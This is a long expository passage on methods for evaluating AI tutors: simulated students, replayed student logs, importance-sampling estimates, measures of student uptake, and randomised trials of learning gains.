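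A tutor doesn't always benefit from sharing a model family with its simulated learner. In TeachArena, Qwen3-Max got the lowest tutoring score of all 17 models even though the learner was also Qwen3-Max, while the newer Qwen3.7-Max came third. The clearest test for favouritism would be to rerun the same tutors with learners and judges from other families and see whether the ranking changed.

Adak and colleagues list other ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. The simulated student may only act confused, so that almost any explanation seems to work. It may also reveal parts of its hidden profile that a real student could not put into words, or learn at an unrealistic speed. They recommend that researchers publish evidence of realistic learner behaviour alongside the tutor's score.

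### Can an imperfect student rank tutors?

A simulated student doesn't always have to be realistic to show which of two tutors is better. If both tutors face the same student, an error that helps them equally doesn't change their ranking. A simulator can therefore be worth using even when its absolute scores are wrong, though this holds only for some kinds of error.

Take the plain-spoken and wordy tutors from earlier, and suppose these are the percentages of students who correct 6x + 4 = 18 after their help:

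| Student | Plain-spoken tutor | Wordy tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 60 | 50 |
| Simulator that is too able | 85 | 75 |
| Simulator that almost always succeeds | 97 | 96 |
| Simulator that absorbs every word | 80 | 90 |

The simulator that is too able and the one that almost always succeeds both rank the tutors correctly. With the second, however, the difference between tutors is so small that an evaluator would need about 2,700 conversations per tutor to make it twice its standard error, compared with about 200 for real students. Simulated conversations are cheap, so the evaluator can solve this problem by running more of them.

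A simulated student that takes in every word gives a wordy tutor an advantage that real students wouldn't. Running more conversations wouldn't correct this bias and would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The risk is realistic, because language models process all of a long message, and Moreau-Pernet's simulated learners solved more problems when the tutor wrote more.

The validity of a ranking also depends on its purpose. Adak and colleagues warn that a simulator good enough to rank questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches by asking questions. Ranking questions requires realistic success rates, while evaluating the tutor requires a realistic response to each kind of help.

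To show that a simulator can rank tutors, researchers would have to test the same tutors with simulated students and with randomly assigned real students, then compare the two rankings. The ranking from real students should preferably be based on a later test they took without help. The tutors should differ in style and include some that are known to be poor. There should also be enough of them that a matching ranking is unlikely to be luck. A simulator that ranked at random would put three tutors in the right order one time in six, but six tutors only one time in 720.

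Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not validate their results with real students. Yang and colleagues came somewhat closer by asking human experts to rate a chess tutor they had trained with StudentSim. The experts found it more accurate, better at guiding and more personalised than both the same tutor without reinforcement learning and a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. This suggests that a more faithful simulator can produce a tutor that experts rate more highly. The ratings don't establish that chess players learned more, or that StudentSim would rank a wider range of tutors correctly.

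Any such check would also have to include tutors trained against the simulator. A simulator that ranks ordinary tutors correctly might still overrate a tutor trained over thousands of conversations to score well with it.

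## Testing on records of real students

Researchers can avoid the problem of unrealistic simulated students by using records of real ones. But the students in those records have already finished their lessons, so they can't respond to a new tutor. The conclusions researchers can draw about the new tutor depend on how they deal with this limitation.

### What a log contains

DataShop, the repository whose format TutorGym uses, held more than 1,600 datasets by 2018 (Koedinger, Stamper and colleagues, 2018, *Data Sharing & Privacy Controls in LearnSphere*). Its basic unit is the transaction, an interaction between the student and the tutoring system (DataShop glossary, 2014). Every hint request, wrong attempt and right attempt counts as one. Software normally records each transaction as two messages, one for the student's action and one for the tutor's response (DataShop, 2013, *Guide to the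 Tutor Message format (v4)*).

Here is an invented log of a student solving 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16, with a few of the format's more than 30 columns:

| Time | Selection | Attempt | Input | Outcome | Knowledge component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:15 | line1 | 1 | 3(2x + 4) = 18 | CORRECT | Undo subtraction |
| 10:02:41 | line2 | 1 | 6x + 4 = 18 | INCORRECT | Multiply out bracket |
| 10:02:58 | line2 | 2 | Hint request | HINT | Multiply out bracket |
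| 10:03:20 | line2 | 3 | 6x + 12 = 18 | CORRECT | Multiply out bracket |
| 10:03:34 | line3 | 1 | 6x = 6 | CORRECT | Undo addition |
| 10:03:41 | line4 | 1 | x = 1 | CORRECT | Divide both sides |

Other columns hold the text of the hint, its place in the hint sequence, and the student's class and school.

The second line is a single step with three transactions. On a learning curve, DataShop treats them as one opportunity to practise brackets and scores it as an error because only the first attempt counts.

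The times also suggest whether a student read a hint. This student took 22 seconds to write a correct line after the hint, long enough to have read it. E-TRIALS's *Action Level Legacy Data*, a guide to logs from the ASSISTments platform, shows a student who enters a wrong answer and then takes three hints in a row at about one second each, probably too fast to read them. But timing is only a rough guide to effort. DataShop measures the time since the previous transaction and leaves the duration blank if it exceeds ten minutes, so nine minutes of thought and nine minutes of inattention look the same.

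The last column depends on someone's judgement. A tutor can often identify which component a correct line used, but a wrong entry may not show what the student was trying to do. In a sample log from LearnLab, wrong entries have no knowledge component.

### Consent, anonymity and access

Before sharing a log through DataShop, its owner must state where it came from, and DataShop's *Sample Selector* help page lists three possibilities. If participants or their parents had to consent, the owner must supply the consent form and an approval letter from an ethics board. If the board approved the study without requiring consent, as it might for ordinary classroom activities, the owner needs only the letter. Logs not originally collected for research, such as a software company's customer records, require neither document.

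A research manager then decides whether the owner may share the data. A consent form that promises "No other researchers will have access to the data files" rules out sharing. If the manager allows sharing, the owner can either open the dataset to everyone with a free account or decide on each access request.

DataShop replaces students' names with codes, but this doesn't guarantee anonymity. ASSISTments' *Terms Of Use For Data* warn that someone may still be able to link records to individuals, and require researchers who discover a student's identity to delete the information and report it. Koedinger and colleagues rate click records without demographic details as low-risk to publish, and discussion boards as much riskier. Conversations with an AI tutor are probably closer to discussion boards, since students can type anything into a chat.

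Some owners add their own conditions. Carnegie Learning, which makes the Cognitive Tutor, limits its logs to academic research and lets researchers publish only summaries, so they couldn't publish one student's log, even with the name removed. It also forbids using the data to reverse engineer its software. A researcher could compare a language model's marks with the tutor's, but training a model to reproduce the tutor would probably break the terms.

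### Putting a model where a student has been

In replay, a program feeds logged actions back into the tutoring system to rebuild the situations students reached. Weitekamp and colleagues use replay to build completeness profiles from student data. With the log above, the program would enter 3(2x + 4) = 18 in the first box and stop, leaving the tutor in the state it was in when the student wrote 6x + 4 = 18.

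The researcher can ask a model to judge that line, choose the tutor's next action or predict the student's next action. The log contains something to compare with each answer, but some comparisons are more useful than others. The original tutor's mark is a good reference if its tutor model is sound, but its hint is only one of many that a good tutor might give. FoundationalASSIST and similar datasets can test predictions because they record what the student actually did next.

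Replay also shows how often each situation arises. Suppose 40 percent of the wrong lines at this point are 6x + 4 = 18 and 1 percent are 5x + 12 = 18. A model that misses the first error would mislead far more students than one that misses the second, but a test that included each error once would score the two models equally.

After the model answers, the program discards the answer and continues with what the student actually did. If the model approves 6x + 4 = 18, a student using it would move on to the third line. But the student in the log asked for a hint 17 seconds later, because the original tutor had marked the line wrong. From then on, the log records a lesson that the new tutor would not have given.

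The log also has no students struggling with 6x = 14, since the original tutor kept them from reaching that equation. A replay score can support the claim that a model marks real students' lines as the original tutor did 92 percent of the time, but not the claim that students would solve more problems with the new tutor.

A simulated student can take over where a real student's log stops being relevant. In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas tested how well simulated students can do this in a beginners' programming course. They gave a model part of a real student's sequence of programs and had it write up to five more. The course's automatic grader marked each one.

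Without extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B produced a counterpart for only 53 percent of the real submissions, because it kept solving the exercise before the student did. Training it on students' programs raised this to 92 percent, but its code still drifted away from the students' code. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its later programs averaged 0.137 below its first, so a real starting point helps a simulation less with every step.

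### Judging a new tutor by an old tutor's decisions

A log of an old tutor's lessons can provide evidence about a new tutor if, in some of those lessons, the old tutor did what the new one would do. Importance sampling is a statistical method that gives these lessons more weight than the others.

The probability of a trajectory, as defined earlier, is a product of the tutor's action probabilities and the student's response probabilities. Students respond to a given action in a given state in the same way whichever tutor takes it, so the response probabilities cancel when we divide the new tutor's product by the old one's. This leaves the weight of a lesson:

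w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) × π_new(a₂ | s₂) × …] / [π_old(a₁ | s₁) × π_old(a₂ | s₂) × …]

If lesson i has weight wᵢ and outcome Rᵢ, the estimated average outcome under the new tutor is

V = (1/n) × [w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ]

The evaluator doesn't need a model of the student, which is the great attraction of this method.

Suppose the old tutor responds to a wrong line by giving a hint with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays silent, while the new one gives a hint with probability 0.8. Each hint in the log has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each silence has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Here are 100 invented lessons with one such decision each:

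| Old tutor's action | Lessons | Students who fixed the line | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 20 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| Silence | 80 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |

With the old tutor, 55 of the 100 students fixed the line. The weighted total is 70, so the new tutor's estimated success rate is 70 percent. The estimate is higher because the new tutor would give hints to four students in five, and 75 percent of students succeeded with a hint, compared with 50 percent without one.

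The method assumes that the log includes everything that affected both the old tutor's choice and the outcome. If a human tutor gave hints mainly to students who looked lost, those students would be weaker than the rest, and the estimate would undervalue hints. The evaluator also can't treat hints that students request as the tutor's decisions, because the student in our log chose to ask for one, and students who ask may differ from those who don't.

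### When a few students decide the result

A lesson's weight is the product of the weights of its decisions. If the tutor makes four decisions and gives a hint each time, the lesson's weight is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. The old tutor would give four hints in a row to only 0.16 percent of its students, compared with 41 percent for the new tutor.

We would expect one or two such students in a log of 1,000, and they would have to represent 41 percent of the new tutor's lessons. There is a 20 percent chance that the log contains none. Each one in the log who succeeds adds 256/1,000, or nearly 26 percentage points, to the estimate.

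We can roughly measure the loss of precision by dividing the number of students by the average squared weight. For one decision, this average is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25. For four decisions it is 3.25⁴, or about 112, so 1,000 logged students provide about as much information as nine students taught by the new tutor. With ten decisions, we would need about 131,000 logged students to match one student taught by the new tutor.

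The method also requires overlap, meaning that the old tutor must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take in the same state. If the old tutor never gave a hint after a first mistake, π_old is zero and the log contains no evidence about such hints. Many tutoring systems follow fixed rules and fail this condition for at least some decisions.

Overlap is harder to get with language models, because two models will almost never write the same message. An evaluator can group messages into types, such as hints, questions and answers, but this assumes that all messages of one type have the same effect. That assumption may fail if, for example, the new model writes clearer hints than the old one. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses importance sampling to evaluate a health coach, and recommends keeping the text generator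 fixed while comparing policies for broader decisions, such as when to use tools. The coach's logs didn't include the probabilities of its past decisions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them, which they acknowledge can bias the results. DataShop has no standard column for these probabilities either, although a researcher can put them in a custom field.

### Making the estimates steadier

If the evaluator scores each line of a solution separately, it can weight each line's result using only the hints given up to that point, because later hints can't have affected it. A success after the first of four hints then has a weight of 4 instead of 256. This reduces the variance without adding bias, but it doesn't help if the only outcome measured is a test at the end.

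Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students. This keeps an estimated success rate from exceeding 100 percent but introduces a small bias.

The health coach's evaluators used clipping, which caps the weights but can introduce a large bias. With a cap of 10, students who got four hints in a row would contribute about 1.6 percent of the average weight instead of 41 percent, so the lesson that the new tutor gives most often would have little effect on the estimate.

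A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses the log to correct it:

V = predicted average + (1/n) × [w₁(R₁ - R̂₁) + w₂(R₂ - R̂₂) + …]

Here R̂ is the outcome the model predicted for a logged lesson. If the predictions are good, the differences are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the old tutor's probabilities are right. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach and adds a way to blend estimates from models with those from weights.

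Another remedy is to estimate the old tutor's probabilities from the log, even when the true ones are known. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that this often reduces the error. In our example, suppose 30 of the 100 students happened to get hints instead of the expected 20. The true probabilities would give the lessons a total weight of 137.5, so the estimate would probably be too high. Using the observed rate of 0.3 would give a total of 100.

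None of these remedies can provide evidence about an action the old tutor never took. The best protection is to build some randomness into the tutor before collecting the log and record the probability of each decision.

### What happened when researchers tried it

*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used a log unusually well suited to the method, from Refraction, a game about fractions in which players split laser beams to power spaceships. For about six weeks, the game chose at random which concept to introduce next, which guaranteed overlap for all 11,300 players. It made at most six of these choices per player.

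The researchers used the log to compare about two dozen policies, then tried four of them with 500 new players each. The adaptive policy that had looked best in the log earned 32 percent more reward than either random choice or the designers' sequence. The average rewards of all four policies with new players fell within the 95 percent intervals the researchers had calculated from the log.

This is good evidence that logs can help choose a policy, although comparing four policies with fairly wide intervals isn't a demanding test of accuracy. The reward also counted concepts completed after the first, because players could quit at any time and the researchers couldn't give them a final test. Finishing levels takes some understanding but doesn't measure learning.

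The same study suggests that it is risky to choose a policy by how well its model predicts. Versions of the model with 15 and 20 hidden states predicted unseen records better than a version with 10, but the policies built on them scored lower under importance sampling. The tutor with deep knowledge tracing also chose problems badly despite accurate predictions.

*HOPE* (2023) measures learning more directly, using the gain from a test before tutoring to a test after it. Its log covers 1,307 students over seven semesters. In the first six, the tutor chose its actions at random. In the last, it used four policies, which gave the researchers real results to compare with their estimates. But because the outcome is measured only once, after ten problems, every decision in the lesson contributes to the weight.

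Other researchers have had far more data but no live test. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) used four logs, the largest with 100,000 students from Pix, a French platform for digital skills. Its policies chose the difficulty of the next exercise. The reward was zero if the student failed the exercise and otherwise rose with its difficulty. By the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights, the best policies beat the logged ones by 39 percent on Pix, 24 and 22 percent on two other logs, and 7 percent on an older ASSISTments log.

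The researchers describe the reward as a proxy for well-judged difficulty, and they deployed nothing, so these figures don't mean that students would learn 39 percent more. The researchers also estimated each student's ability from the complete record, including answers that a live tutor wouldn't have seen yet. On Pix, they had to exclude the first exercise because the system gives everyone the same one.

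The older ASSISTments log shows why evaluators should compare several estimates. The researchers' student model predicted that the policy it rated optimal would earn a reward 21 percent higher than the logged policy's, but the estimate from the weighted log data was 16 percent lower than the logged policy's. Girard and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the model's poor calibration on that log. An evaluator who had used only the model would have recommended a policy that is probably worse than the logged one.

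Small logs are a problem even for careful methods. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that many tutoring policies come from fewer than 3,000 student records and can be ineffective, partly because they generalise badly to unusual students. At best, importance sampling provides evidence that a policy would have earned a higher average reward with students like those in the log, but it provides little evidence about how the policy would work for a student with rare difficulties.

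### Whether students follow the help

Logs are more direct evidence of how students use existing tutors. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined nine collections of tutoring chats to test an assumption behind many benchmarks, that a student who gets a good hint will try to use it. They use the term "student uptake" for how far a student follows a tutor's help instead of steering the conversation elsewhere.

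GPT-5-mini read each chat up to a given turn and rated both sides from 1 to 5. A tutor gets a high scaffolding score for withholding the answer, addressing the student's specific mistake, asking a guiding question and giving only a small hint. A student's rating x becomes an uptake score between 1 and -1 through the formula (3 - x)/2. If a tutor asked "What does the 3 multiply?", the scores might look like this:

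| Student's reply | Rating | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms, so 6x + 12 = 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Both terms. Is that true for any bracket? | 2 | 0.5 |
| The 2x, I think, but what if I divide first? | 3 | 0 |
| Can I divide by 3 instead? | 4 | -0.5 |
| No, just tell me what x is | 5 | -1 |

The researchers averaged the scores within each chat and then across each dataset. They report a total of 9,490 chats, but the counts for the nine datasets add up to 9,098.

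| Dataset | Students | Chats | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark data* | | | | |
| MathDial | School, simulated | 2,018 | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | School, mixed | 374 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | School, real | 1,971 | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | School, simulated | 1,920 | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| *Deployed chatbots that scaffold* | | | | |
| CoMTA | School, real | 162 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
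| RECIPE4U | University, real | 417 | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | University, real | 422 | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| *Deployed chatbots that don't scaffold* | | | | |
| StudyChat | University, real | 1,732 | 1.67 | -0.02 |
| MathsChat | University, real | 82 | 1.41 | -0.07 |

Mean uptake was 0.59 to 0.80 in the benchmark data, 0.30 to 0.68 with deployed chatbots that scaffold, and about zero with those that don't. Doing well on the benchmark conversations therefore involves little testing with students who ignore the tutor's questions, change the subject or demand the answer.

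The scaffolding scores are fairly trustworthy. People had labelled one reply in each of 550 pairs as good scaffolding and the other as poor, and the judge scored the good one higher in 93.8 percent of the pairs. The uptake scores are less certain. Two people reviewed 282 chats and agreed with the judge on 78.9 percent of them on average, but they saw its scores first, which may have influenced them. Agreement fell to 57 percent for chats with an average rating near 2, where it was hard to tell whether students were only answering or also adding something of their own. Confusing a 1 with a 0.5 could shift the benchmark averages somewhat but couldn't explain the difference between 0.75 and zero.

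The cause of that difference is harder to establish. Neagu and colleagues emphasise that real students can ignore a chatbot with little social consequence, whereas ignoring a human tutor might seem rude. That is plausible, and the real students in QATD2k, who had human tutors, scored 0.76. But age or the kind of work could explain much of the pattern, because every dataset of school students scored at least 0.59 and every dataset of university students scored 0.36 or less. CoMTA's score may also be unusually high because its creators selected examples of effective use. The scores near zero are partly a result of how the measure is defined, since a chatbot that simply gives answers offers little scaffolding for students to take up.

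In the deployed chatbots, more scaffolding went with somewhat more uptake. The correlation was 0.35 for chatbots that scaffold and 0.31 for those that don't. This doesn't show that scaffolding makes students cooperate, because a student's behaviour can also affect the chatbot's score. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot asked guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, then gave it, which lowered its score.

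Neagu and colleagues argue that low uptake need not harm learning, and their examples support this. When a chatbot suggested the quadratic formula, one student asked whether another method would work and scored -0.5. Another student replied to a full worked solution with their own working, perhaps to check it, and scored -1. A student who replies only "I don't know" gets a perfect 1, because they haven't tried to change direction. A student who asks for the answer may be avoiding work or making a sensible choice after hours of being stuck, and it's often impossible to tell which from the chat alone.

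Researchers can therefore use these logs to support claims about how students behaved with particular tutors, and designers of simulated students can use them to reproduce a wider range of behaviour. The logs don't show which students learned. A student who ignores the question about the 3 and divides both sides instead may still understand brackets, and a researcher could check by also recording the student's next unaided attempt at a bracket.

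## Whether evaluation scores predict that people learn

Benchmark scores would be useful to schools if tutors that do well on benchmarks, or with simulated students, also taught people more. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing such scores with measured learning gains across a range of tutors. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from trials that measured what people could do after using a tutor.

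### Four results that can differ

Suppose a tutor has just helped a student solve 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16. A researcher could go on to measure any of these:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance with help | The student finished the equation using the tutor's hints |
| Performance afterwards without help | Ten minutes later, the student solves 5(3x + 2) - 4 = 21 alone |
| Delayed retention | The student solves a similar equation a month later |
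| Transfer | The student writes 3(2x + 4) for the cost when three families each buy two tickets and a $4 programme |

A tutor can improve students' results while they use it but harm their later results without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye, summarised in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026). Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 got better marks in practice, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. A second version, which gave hints and withheld answers, removed the harm, but *Turning Errors into Successes* reports that its users learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes.

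Most of the tests in earlier sections either don't measure a student's performance or measure it while the student has help. One example is the success rate of a simulated student that still has the conversation in its prompt.

### Why researchers assign tutors at random

Students who choose to use an AI tutor may be keener than students who don't, or more worried about failing, and either difference could affect their test scores. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tutor at random, so the groups should be similar on average in every other way. If their later scores differ by more than chance would explain, the tutor probably caused the difference.

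A trial also needs a comparison group, because people improve even without a tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on new questions modelled on the GRE, an American graduate-school admissions test. Each student then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help.

The published costs for human tutoring, $75 an hour and $4.81 per percentage point gained, imply that students with human tutors improved by about 15.6 points. Students with AI tutors improved by nearly as much, about 6 points more than the video group, so the video group must have gained roughly 9 points, perhaps from reviewing their mistakes and getting used to the test. A developer who reported only before-and-after scores would credit the AI tutors with more than twice their real effect.

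Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations:

d = (average score with the tutor - average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

With n students in each group, the standard error of the effect size d is about √(2/n), and d has to be about twice that to be statistically significant. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a median of about 36 students per group among the experiments in a recent review of ChatGPT's effects on learning. A study of that size has a standard error of 0.24, so only an estimated effect of 0.46 or more would be significant. If the true effect were 0.15, every significant positive result from such a study would overstate it at least threefold.

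Pooling small studies doesn't fix this if researchers mainly publish the significant ones. Pooled results can also be unreliable for other reasons. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that combined earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### The evidence ladder

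Adak and colleagues sort studies of tutoring with language models by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports. Their ladder has five levels:

| Level | Strongest evidence | Studies at this level | At this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or a single response works as intended | 12 | 88 |
| E2 | The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 |
| E3 | The tutor affects a later task or behaviour in the conversation | 17 | 27 |
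| E4 | People learn, as measured by a test | 9 | 10 |
| E5 | People retain the learning or apply it to something new | 1 | 1 |

A high score on a rubric for tutoring replies is E2 evidence. Of the 88 studies, 76 provide evidence at level E2 or higher, but only 10 measure human learning and only one measures transfer or delayed retention.

The ladder does not rank studies by quality. A careful comparison of tutoring replies may be much better research than a badly run classroom trial, but it can't show that anyone learned. The low counts also aren't failure rates, because a study of a simulated student or an automatic grader may not have set out to measure learning. But even among the 62 studies with an explicit teaching policy, only 10 measured learning.

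Walker and colleagues' review, which Stanford's AI Hub for Education published in November 2026, covers a wider range of AI tools but includes only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 1,686 papers in the hub's collection at the end of June, 52 met that standard, up from 20 in the previous review. A language model did the first round of screening, so the reviewers may have missed some qualifying papers. Most of the new studies involved college students and other adults, but five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools.

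The review finds that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use improves learning consistently. Several studies included a delayed test. In two American studies, gains lasted between three days and a week. In a Brazilian study, students who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had prepared without it. The reviewers found no evidence on whether AI tools can produce lasting gains.

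### Explaining an error or helping to fix it

A benchmark can reward a tutor for clearly explaining a student's mistake, but such explanations may do little for learning. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, 400 American adults learned to write equations for fencing problems. One problem had 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and its answer was 2x + 2y - 10 = 500. The researchers screened out people who could already solve a basic fencing problem.

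After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a standard explanation. A third got the standard explanation and, if they had made an error, a few sentences about it from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which acted as a Socratic tutor by asking guiding questions. One participant in this group wrote an equation that left out a whole side of the yard to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant then got the equation right.

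Everyone took a test immediately afterwards. The table shows average scores in percent, average practice time, and how helpful people found the feedback, from 1 to 6.

| Feedback | Minutes | Helpfulness | Practised skills | Skill from the screening question | Combined skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 4.2 | 41 | 66 | 46 |
| Standard explanation | 6.8 | 4.4 | 48 | 64 | 41 |
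| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 4.8 | 42 | 60 | 36 |
| Socratic tutor | 13.3 | 5.0 | 54 | 66 | 42 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Personalised explanations had no detectable advantage over standard ones on any of the three measures.

The Socratic result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value was .048, just below the usual threshold, and the other two test measures showed no benefit. The Socratic group also practised for nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent another six minutes on problems. However, the researchers had predicted that the Socratic tutor wouldn't help, so they were unlikely to have been biased towards finding a benefit.

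The tutor guided people to a correct equation after 64 percent of their errors. People who fixed more errors this way did better on the test, but they may simply have been quicker learners.

Results from other trials conflict on whether withholding answers helps. In one trial that Walker and colleagues summarise, 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Those who were given the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher afterwards than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. A benchmark that always rewards withholding the answer would have given the less effective feedback a higher score.

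### The same chatbot, different results

Chung and colleagues ran a five-month trial with high-school students in Taipei who were learning Python. Every student had the same chatbot, which helped on request but avoided giving answers until the student had made a real effort. Half of the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

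The algorithm estimates how well each student performs at first, how fast they learn and the highest level they could reach with practice. It couldn't use ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing. A student's first attempt at a program nearly always fails, often from a typing mistake, so ordinary tracing would never have rated any student as having mastered anything.

A language model supplies much of the evidence by counting serious attempts and judging the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. For example, asking what a variable represents suggests more progress than asking for the answer. The algorithm maintains many possible estimates and updates their probabilities after each problem. To choose the next problem, it simulates many sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence that leads to the best performance. Then it repeats the process with the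 new evidence.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without AI. Those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues say some estimates equate this with six to nine months of schooling, which makes a modest effect sound very large.

The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. It excludes those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. The researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. With about 385 students per group, the standard error is roughly 0.07 before any adjustment for students' backgrounds, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 0.15.

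Scoring a tutor's replies can miss differences in how much people learn. In this trial, a test of the chatbot alone would have produced the same score for both groups because they had the same chatbot, yet one group learned more.

Walker and colleagues report that a larger trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) involved 6,997 students in 20 American middle schools. The researchers assigned students to practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor and, independently, to move on either freely or only after three correct answers in a row.

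The AI tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a delayed test. It helped with one practised item, but only for students who needed three correct answers to advance. Perhaps students had more reason to use the explanations when they couldn't move on without understanding. Fasiang and Barshay report in *From the Field* that Oreopoulos cautions against concluding that mastery learning is the best way to use AI, since the researchers tested only four combinations.

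### Students who ignore the tutor

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo as part of daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and only 14.5 percent of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

The Khanmigo trial found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on standardized tests. Another study found a gain of about 0.10 for similar amounts of Khan Academy practice without generative AI, and a pooled analysis of human tutoring found 0.32. These studies involved different students and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think Khanmigo added much to the benefit of the practice.

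The Socratic tutor in the fencing experiment avoided low use by starting a conversation after every answer. But in a trial with 90 programming students that Walker and colleagues describe, a tutor that offered hints unprompted did no better than one that waited for students to ask.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland that show how much the setting can matter. In the first, an Arizona school district gave 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a virtual whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems. Students who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who solved fewer or none.

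Half of the students reached two problems a week, an unusually high share for educational software. Liu suspects they liked talking to an avatar of their own teacher. Only 6 percent used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, so most students had very little tutoring.

In the second study, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant lowered students' engagement and grades.

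It is tempting to conclude that younger students benefit from AI tutors and college students don't, but the two studies differ in more than age. The Goblins study wasn't randomised, so the students who used it most may have been the ones who would have improved anyway. The Maryland study was randomised and is better evidence of cause and effect, although it has fewer independent comparisons than its number of students suggests. Students who share a professor tend to get similar results, which reduces the effective sample size:

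Effective number = total students / [1 + (m - 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of students per class and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between classes. With ρ = 0.1, 900 students in 30 classes of 30 would provide about as much information as 231 independent students.

Teachers can also build AI into lessons successfully. Walker and colleagues report a randomised trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs and then discussed the work as a class. These lessons raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, and students who were already strong gained more. The trial compared the whole package with ordinary lessons, so the AI may account for only part of the gain.

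Keeping students engaged doesn't ensure that they learn more. Adak and colleagues mention a tutor, Ruffle&Riley, that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant short-term learning advantage.

### Comparisons with human teachers

Trials that compare AI tutors with people also reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial by a University of Cambridge team at one English college. The team randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students worked on hard mathematics problems in two 20-minute rounds. The AI tutor and the teachers gave hints without stating the answer.

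Among the 149 students whose answers were analysed, those with a teacher solved the most problems. Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with a teacher, but 19.2 percent of them felt stressed afterwards, compared with 5.8 percent of the teacher group and 32 percent of the search group. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their guidance. Because students had help while they worked, the trial measured assisted performance, and we can't tell which group would have done best alone the next day.

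Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. If that is right, a benchmark that checks only accuracy would miss the main weakness. Tes's *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports similar findings and that one AI tool had trouble giving high-quality feedback.

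StudentBench found no such gap when students took a test without help. After adjustment for starting scores and other differences, students with AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than students with human tutors, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. That whole interval is within the 4.09-point difference that the researchers had decided to treat as equivalent.

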